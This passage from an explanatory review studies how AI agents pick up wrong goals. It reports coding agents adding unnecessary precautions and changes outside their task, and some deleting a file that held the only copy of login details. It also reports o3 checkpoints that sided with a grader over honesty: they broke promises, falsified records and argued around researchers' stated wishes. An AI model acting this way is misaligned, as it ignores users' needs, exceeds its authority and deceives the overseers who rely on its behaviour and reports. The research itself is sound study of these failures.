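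Even with the decisive fact present, eight models took unnecessary precautions in 11% to 59% of their runs. Claude Opus 5 did so most often, although it completed more tasks than all but one of the other models. Unsurprisingly, 93% of the runs with unnecessary precautions still passed the tests. But developers would have accepted only 38% of the working results with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of those without such precautions.

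The decisive fact halved the models' rate of unnecessary precautions on average, from 48% to 24%, but some facts had far more effect than others. When the instruction stated how much checking was enough, the rate of excessive checking fell from 79% to 26%. When the evidence showed that someone else, or an automatic system, already handled a risk, the rate fell only from 22% to 21%.

Luo and colleagues compare this to human risk management, in which people find it hard to stop taking precautions without a stated limit. The location of the evidence may also matter, because the facts that worked best were in the instruction, while many of the others were in the project's files. If agents make poor use of evidence in the project, they will miss requirements it implies and add precautions it makes unnecessary. Using that evidence better would then reduce both errors.

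Agents also make unwanted additions that aren't precautions. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), AI judges found changes outside the scope of the task in 50% to 65% of the ag, solutions that worked but were longer than the human one. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent that solved a task with a 24-line change when it worked alone. When it worked with an AI reviewer, the reviewer asked a reasonable question about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, which led the agent to treat that possibility as a requirement. It added the function along with other changes and failed the hidden tests.

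Agents sometimes do unwanted work because they take a request too literally. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents kept changing sound code when users repeatedly asked for improvements, sometimes deleting what they had added a few turns earlier. These agents treated each new request as proof that the code still needed work.

How sure should an agent be before it acts on an unstated requirement? Suppose it thinks the requirement is real with probability *p*, that leaving it out would do harm *L* if it is real, and that adding it would do harm *C* if it isn't. Acting on it is worthwhile when

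$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

In the payment case, *L* is the harm of charging customers twice and *C* is the downside of adding a small extra check. If *L* is nine times *C*, the agent should add the check once it thinks the requirement is more than 10% likely to be real.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder where an old-looking file held the only copy of some login details. Several agents deleted that file along with the rubbish. Across paired tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt said what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when that statement was missing. A tester who lists the limits in the prompt therefore won't learn whether the agent can infer them.

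It is less clear whether models that are better at inferring requirements also overreach more. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) had AI systems continue real coding sessions in which the user now only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3, which gained the most from inference in TiGanEval, treated such questions as requests for changes about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. But overreach across all scenarios was low, with Kimi K3 averaging 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and one model is too few to establish a pattern.

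A model can also avoid unwanted additions by doing too little. *PASK* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a user needed help they hadn't asked for. Qwen3.5-Flash scored 93 on cases where the user needed nothing, but only 29 on cases where the user did need help. It would do well on a benchmark that counted only unwanted additions.

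## Goals fixed by training

Training can leave an agent with the wrong goal even if every reward was right, because a proxy that leads to the same actions as the intended goal earns the same reward. The filing agent that never saw an unpaid bill in training is an example.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

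The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to play well from thousands of varied levels, but not that the points came from reaching the coin.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Variation close to the usual spot isn't always enough, though. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

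The CoinRun agent learned to get to the end of the level, but it might have been moving right or heading for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was moving right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different proxies for the coin.

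Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy is easier to detect or comes up more often. In another of their games, the agent scores by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

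### Following a partner who is wrong

The CoinRun agent got no sign that it had failed until the level was over. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could observe its running score, so it could detect its mistakes as it made them. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, gaining points for each correct visit and losing them for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

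The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, losing more and more points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. An ideal agent would have lost points once or twice, stopped following and worked out the order for itself. But in training the partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to distinguish following a partner from visiting the spheres in the correct order.

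In this case the agent received the evidence against its goal and did nothing with it, much like the coding agents that ran a test, printed a violation and never fixed it. A coding agent might respond to a reminder, but this one needed new training. The suggested remedy was to train it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones.

The training data may even contain evidence that separates the two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent scores by eating apples and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. When episodes lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been eating apples. During training it had scored from eating apples and never from picking up shields, but the difference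 between the goals had affected its score too little to matter. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

### What predicts the goal

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal but doesn't predict which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the goal from the agent's training history.

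The researchers trained agents to search small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

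Each agent's choices between two objects were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training determined how it should choose. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, though one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in an agent trained to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both teams used the same training algorithm, so the preference must depend on other details, such as the network or how the objects look.

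Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the old goal interfered with the new one. Training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the agent's preference for red, but the agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

### How latent policy gradients work

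To predict these effects, Brown and Young simulate training with a handful of numbers in place of the network. They call the method latent policy gradients. Let φ be a list marking which features an object has, and let *w* be a list of ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much that value spills over to others. The model predicts that an agent alone with the object will reach it with probability *p* = *e*ᵛ/(1 + *e*ᵛ). The simulation then repeatedly adjusts *w* in the direction that would earn more reward:

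$$\Delta w \propto (1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Here τ accounts for agents pursuing their goals imperfectly. Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object, *v*, until it reaches the same target, 1/τ. The more value the object already has, the less that stage adds.

A simplified case shows how an old goal interferes with a new one. The target is 1, every feature starts at zero, and all features gain value at the same rate with no spillover.

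| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between the color and the shape. The cross shape gets 0.25, half the value it would have had without the earlier training.

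The real features gain value at different rates. In the fitted matrix, the strengths are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. An agent starting from zero would therefore put about two thirds of the value of a red cross on its shape, but more than half the value of a red diamond on its colour. This matches what the agents did.

The same arithmetic appears in the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn associations. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer surprises it. Psychologists call this blocking.

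Brown and Young fitted a single model with 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. Each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. Where an agent clearly preferred one object in a pair, the model predicted which one 87.7% of the time, or 79% if the test excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. With those episodes included, a model that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3% of the time, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages adds little overall, since a model that ignored it reached 87.1%.

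These results come from one kind of network, one algorithm, one kind of maze and one training run for each history. The method also assumes that the values of features can be added together, which suits coloured shapes better than a goal such as "file it only if the business has paid". Brown and Young hope to extend it to language models, which also go through several stages of training.

### From the corner to the cheese

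The goal an agent pursues can also change during a single stage of training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, May 2026) followed a simulated mouse as it learned to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Episodes in which "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" required different behavior were therefore common from the start.

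The mouse still typically learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. Early in training it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on one of the shortest routes. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase, which 96 of 105 runs had reached by the end of training.

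An explanation comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They analyse an idealised learner that updates its beliefs about which parameters are good as it sees more episodes. After *n* episodes, the learner favours whichever kind of solution has the lowest value of approximately

$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

*G* is the solution's regret, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible. λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely its parameters must be set for it to work. When *n* is small, a simple solution can be favored despite its higher regret. As *n* increases, the regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a more complex solution with lower regret eventually replaces it.

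Suppose seeking the cheese has a complexity 50 higher and a regret 0.1 lower than seeking the corner. The idealised learner switches to the cheese after about 4,200 episodes. If the cheese leaves the corner so rarely that the difference in regret is only 0.01, the switch takes about 55,000 episodes. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the learner never switches from the simpler solution. Actual training differs in that it adjusts one set of parameters incrementally, but in the grid experiments the regret did fall in sudden steps as the estimated complexity rose.

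A few unusual starting positions had a large effect on whether the mouse switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. In these positions, the cheese was one square from the corner along one wall and the mouse started along the other. When the May study removed them from training, the share of runs that ended up seeking the cheese fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference (89%). One plausible reason is that in the first set of positions, a mouse heading for the corner ends up one square from the cheese, so a single stray move can earn a reward and help the mouse learn what the reward is for.

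Chance also plays a part. With slightly different settings, 25 of 104 runs skipped the corner phase. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, so no direction had an advantage, most networks still processed one or two directions differently from the others internally. These directions varied from run to run and depended mainly on the parameters' random starting values.

### Why correct labels are not enough

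If the reward is always right, more careful grading can't solve the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version of this point. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, *U* and *Ũ*, if the same policies are best for both under every distribution σ of training cases:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]$$

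This is goal-environment ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues assume that training always produces an agent that does as well as possible on the training distributions, and that it may produce any such agent. They also assume that somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for *Ũ* scores very badly on *U*. Training on *U* may therefore produce an agent that pursues *Ũ* in new situations. An agent that switches to *Ũ* only outside training still does as well as possible in training, so the assumptions allow it.

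In one example, developers train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, using accurate labels from a human engineer. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say, and both would match every label. The two differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the agent's help. More labels of the same kind wouldn't determine which one the agent learns, because both would match those too.

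The impossibility result shows only that correct feedback can't guarantee the intended goal when the training method has no bias toward any of the agents that score equally well. Real training methods do have biases, as the maze and cheese examples show. These could favour the intended goal, but in CoinRun they favoured the wrong one. The proof doesn't give the probability of either outcome, so developers who want to rely on such a bias have to find out by experiment what it favours.

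### How far training resembles hypothesis testing

A thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end are much like a thousand triples that fit both "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising triple", because every result is consistent with both candidates. If so, more levels of this kind should create no pressure towards the coin, while levels that move it should, and the CoinRun results agree. Longer training did replace the proxy with the true goal in the cheese study, but this fits the same explanation, since the cheese was away from the corner in most episodes and the mouse therefore had plenty of evidence that separated the two goals.

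The comparison is less reliable about how many contrary cases an agent needs. In Wason's game, a single "yes" to 1-2-10 refutes the narrow rule. A single failed level refutes nothing in training, because it only lowers an average. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how much this matters. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could be perfect by the proxy and still do badly by the true goal. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and each level's score runs from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most one point on each of these, so

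$$\text{average shortfall} \le \alpha$$

Suppose α is the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no greater than ε, the agent can still be pursuing the proxy. If one level in a thousand distinguishes the two, pursuing the proxy loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. Again, this shows only what can happen. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change most agents' behaviour, although ignoring it would have lost them very little reward.

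The person who proposes triples in Wason's game also holds the hypothesis, but in training the designer chooses most of the cases, so any advice to look for failures has to be advice to the designer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search with a second program, which keeps looking for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent then trains on those levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program will tend to move the cheese away from the corner, even if nobody suspects that the corner is a proxy.

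They prove that an agent whose worst-case shortfall is within ε of the minimum will also score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Existing programs, which only approximate this search, produced fewer misplaced goals than ordinary training on random levels but didn't eliminate them. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct on them. It would not help with the engineer's labels, because the engineer can't label the revealing cases correctly.

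The designer doesn't control everything the agent experiences, because the agent's own actions determine which rewards it receives. An agent that runs past a moved coin scores nothing and may get no hint of what would have scored. This may be why the near misses mattered so much to the mouse. An agent may learn more from cases where its habits take it close to the true goal than from cases that differ sharply from the proxy. The comparison with rule discovery would suggest using the sharply different cases, but a person in that task who proposes 1-2-10 gets an informative answer whatever they believe.

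Early success has similar effects in both settings, but for different reasons. An agent that gets good results from a narrow guess has little reason to explore, and it may be weighing the risk of a failed attempt against what it could learn. An agent that already values red gains little from learning to value crosses, and training adjusts it less as its reward approaches the maximum, without the agent weighing anything. Explaining that exploration is safe might change the first agent's behaviour but would not change the second's.

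In other respects, training is only analogous to hypothesis testing. The CoinRun agent never stated a guess about its goal that anyone could check, and its actor and critic would have implied different guesses. The size principle doesn't apply either, because a narrow goal earns no more reward than a broad one if both lead to the same actions. In that case, the agent learns whichever goal the training method happens to favour.

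The agents in these experiments had to move on every turn, so they could not suspend judgment, as a person can after noticing that two rules fit all the evidence. When the coin and the end of the level were in different places, they went to one or the other. Shah and colleagues suggest training several networks that all do well on the same data and having them defer to a person when they disagree. Their disagreement would show that more than one rule fits the data, provided that the networks don't all learn the same rule.

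## Guessing what the grader rewards

A language model can learn a proxy that the CoinRun agent could not. Its training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train and test models, so it can infer that something is probably scoring its answer, and then predict which answer would score well.

### One question for every task

Suppose developers train a model to file documents, write letters and repair software, with a separate grader for each task. The rule "file the bills" helps only with the filing. "Work out what the user needs" helps with all three tasks, and so does "work out what the grader checks". If every grader rewards exactly what users need, the reward can't favour one of these strategies over the other.

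A designer can add training cases that separate an ordinary proxy from the true goal, as moving the coin did. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model treats each new case as another chance to work out what the grader rewards. If it guesses correctly, it gets full marks, so training doesn't penalise reward-seeking on cases that the grader scores correctly. Cases that the grader scores wrongly make the problem worse. If the filing grader gives a point for every document containing the word "bill", a model that leaves out unpaid bills to serve the owner loses points, while a model that includes them to satisfy the grader does not.

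Reward-seeking isn't inevitable. *Physics of RL*, an online essay built around a small mathematical model of training, gives the extreme case of a model that has memorised a good action for every training task. Even a model that cheats may not be seeking reward, since it may have picked up the habit of skipping difficult software tests without ever thinking about who scores them.

The two strategies lead to different answers when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved partway through training) was asked for a random odd number. The request appeared next to a stray-looking block of data that described a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered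 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To measure reward-seeking, a researcher has to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Stating the new information in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. One model that Højmark and colleagues studied reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, which makes a reward-seeker look like a loyal assistant.

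They therefore change the belief by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text. The text consists of invented research papers, news articles and textbook passages, written as if some claim about the grader were true. For example, the documents may describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of processing a list in Python, over ordinary loops.

If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may just have put comprehensions at the front of its mind. To deal with these alternatives, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, and train two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one copy's documents the grader (*G*) prefers a feature *f* and the other authority (*D*)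 prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce *f*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Three idealised models show how to read it, with comprehensions as the feature *f* and users as the other authority.

| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't | Comprehensions when users like them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
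|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Both copies read about comprehensions and loops, so a mere reminder of either should affect them about equally and cancel out.

Real models have no label for what they follow, so the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to have known leanings. One version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to flatter the user, another to flatter the grader, and a third to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the authority it had learned to flatter.

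### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

They began with harmless coding style choices, such as using comprehensions and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

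The more worrying test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
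|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%, and a developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model valued keeping promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent to the model, whichever behavior the grader was said to reward. That is a reason to trust the gap between the two rates more than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified records, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the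 late checkpoint.

Training a model to cheat also increased its shift towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. On comprehensions, the unmodified model shifted by an average of 33 points and the cheating version by 86. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had also trained to cheat shifted far less, which is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had taken to cheating less thoroughly.

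The effect doesn't appear in every model that has had reinforcement learning. For a course project, the blogger vigji tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after that training, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). One small project can't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the results.

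### More reasoning about grading

Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked this behavior through the same stretch of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story, as when a tabletop game player chooses a move using knowledge that the character couldn't have.

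On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. On engineering tests, the model never mistook the task for an alignment test, but there too it reasoned more about grading and oversight in general as training went on.

In the test with the falsified records, reasoning about grading became steadily more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the late checkpoints were not just thinking for longer. Behaviour did not get consistently better or worse as this reasoning increased. In a test where the model could change its answers to a survey before a safety board saw them, the rate of misconduct rose and fell during training but ended close to where it began.

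OpenAI's later training, which did include alignment, reduced reasoning about grading much more in one test than in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about grading fell only from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. In the record-keeping test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model behaved much better in the second test, but they can't yet tell whether it acquired better reasons or just stopped writing the old ones down.

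The habit is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled. It isn't confined to o3, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a detector that reads a model's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Such awareness isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model can be aware of its grader and still do what the user wants.

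### A false belief and an ignored wish

An agent trying to please a grader can fail by misjudging what the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya illustrate this with a model that correctly recognises an alignment test. The test is meant to reward refusing a dangerous instruction, but the model concludes that it rewards following any instruction. The model complies, and so fails by both the grader's standard and the developers'. The case is only an illustration, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't say how often such mistakes happen, but Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar ones in the written reasoning of leading models.

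More training tends to correct a wrong guess about the grader, because wrong guesses lose reward, but it may correct nothing else. A model that learns "this kind of test rewards refusal" will refuse in that kind of test, and may have no other reason to refuse.

The odd-number case is a different failure. The model had read the user's wishes in plain words and had no false belief about them, but it gave an even number anyway. The broken promises are the same kind of failure, except that the model went against its developers' wishes instead of a user's. The late checkpoint had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and its reasoning often acknowledged the conflict before it sided with the grader. The researchers had invented what the documents taught it, but the model still failed to act on what it believed its developers wanted. This reading assumes that the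 model had absorbed the beliefs about both the grader and the leadership. If the fine-tuning had taught it about the grader but left it unsure about the leadership, some of the gap would reflect ignorance of the developers' wishes.

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt paired an instruction with a hint that a different answer would earn reward. Late in the same stretch of o3's training, the model sometimes followed the hint even after being told explicitly that the researchers did not want this. In some runs it argued that the researchers really intended it to follow the hint.

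People in Gorman's experiments similarly dismissed unwelcome results as errors. Unlike the coding agents that may have overlooked a printed violation, the model discussed the statement and reasoned its way around it. This makes the failure hard to classify from the written reasoning alone. If the model was convinced by its argument, it had a false belief about what people wanted. But it may also have understood what they wanted and ignored it, using the argument to justify the rewarded answer.

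### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* asks when training should make reward-seeking more common. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *s* the average reward of such attempts and ℓ the average reward of the others, the model's expected reward is

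$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The essay calls ℓ the local skill because it comes from habits that suit one kind of task, such as filing the bills. Reward-seeking starts out rare but has an advantage, meaning that *s* is greater than ℓ. That might happen if working out what the tests will check leads a model to handle an awkward case that its habits would have missed.

Training increases *R* by adjusting the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The slope of *R* with respect to the log-odds is

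$$p(1-p)(s-\ell)$$

When *p* is tiny, reward-seeking attempts are too rare for training to reinforce them much. Local skill also improves with practice, so the advantage *s* − ℓ shrinks and may vanish before reward-seeking has become common. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking therefore becomes common only if local skill improves slowly enough, or reward-seeking attempts improve fast enough, to preserve that advantage.

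Training on a variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking over the local skills that compete with it. Asking what the grader rewards is useful in filing, letter-writing and programming, so reinforcing it in one may strengthen it in the others. Knowing which documents to file doesn't help with programming, so adding programming tasks doesn't speed up the learning of that skill.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose there are *N* kinds of task, and each passes on a share *c* of its reinforcement of reward-seeking to every other kind. The total reinforcement is then multiplied by *K* = 1 + *c*(*N* − 1). Let *G* be the advantage *s* − ℓ added up over training, times the learning rate, until the local skills catch up. Starting from a small probability *p*₀, reward-seeking takes over if

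$$K\,G > \frac{1}{p_0}$$

If *G* is 5, *c* is 0.1 and 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, training on a single kind of task raises that share only to about 1.05%. With more than about 190 kinds, reward-seeking takes over. If it starts at 0.1%, the threshold is nearly 2,000 kinds. A strategy that is ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many kinds of task to take over. The essay's own simulations show a similar relation, with the threshold forming a nearly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

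The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfers between tasks add up, that both kinds of attempt can eventually become perfect, and that getting better at one does nothing for the other. Most importantly, it assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. The essay calls some of these assumptions unrealistic. The same pattern held in more elaborate simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity, but those simulations kept the main assumptions.

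Training on more kinds of task could matter even if the total amount of practice stayed the same. Each local skill would get less practice, while a strategy that works everywhere would still benefit from all of it. Arguments like this one are hard to judge without measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups.

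The argument from variety also applies to other skills that are useful across many tasks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example. Working out what the user needs is another, and if the graders are accurate, variety should favour it too. Whether the model comes to rely on that or on guessing what the grader rewards then depends on how common each strategy was at the start, how easily the model improves at each, and how often the graders reward something users don't want. The o3 results are compatible with the theory but don't test it, because the researchers followed one training run and did not compare more varied training with less. *Physics of RL* proposes running that comparison on small models, by making reward-seeking artificially common and useful and then training on different numbers of environments.

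### Other explanations for its growth

A trait can spread during training without helping to earn any reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks and mentions a grader in 20 of them. Fifty attempts succeed, including 15 of those 20. The mentions don't help, but the model happens to make them when it is being careful, and the care makes success more likely. If training made the model imitate only its successes, it would mention a grader in 30% of attempts instead of 20%.

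*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success, tracked these changes very well. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it to begin with.

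Hitchhiking could explain why o3 wrote more about grading. It explains the broken promises less completely, because a habit of mentioning graders would not by itself make the model's behaviour change with its beliefs about them. But the sensitivity to those beliefs could itself have grown alongside some other ability that earned the reward. The fine-tuning experiment shows that the sensitivity grew, but not why.

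How a model behaves before reinforcement learning may matter as much as the variety of the tasks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes training in which strategies that a model happens to try early get reinforced and crowd out others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar in practice. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each was beforehand and how much better than the alternatives it scored, which was more accurate than using the starting rate alone. They didn't study reward-seeking, but if the same holds for it, two developers could use identical tasks and graders and get different results because one model had already learned to think about graders in earlier training.

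A model that follows its grader may also care about something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that satisfies graders so that developers won't modify it and interfere with some other goal. It would show the same grader gap as a model that wanted approval for its own sake, as long as it believed the grader's verdict could affect that goal.

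## Making agents test or ask before they commit

Better tests can help an agent that has misunderstood its task, but they won't redirect a model that is optimizing for its grader. Psychologists found two ways to get people to test a hidden rule more widely, and *Failing to Falsify* tried both on language models.

### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

The first prompt used Tweney's two-rule version of the task, so on each turn the model had to state one rule for the triples that fitted (DAX) and another for those that didn't (MED). The second prompt adapted the training in opposites by telling the model to reverse one feature of the example before each test. It also advised testing triples that "both confirm and contradict your current idea", so its benefits may not come from opposites alone. The games were otherwise the same as before. The table gives the percentage of games in which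 each model found the rule.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Ordinary prompt | Two rules | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34 | 58 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35 | 50 | 46 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73 | 78 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23 | 13 | 29 |
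| Qwen3-32B | off | 33 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21 | 20 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11 | 14 | 16 |

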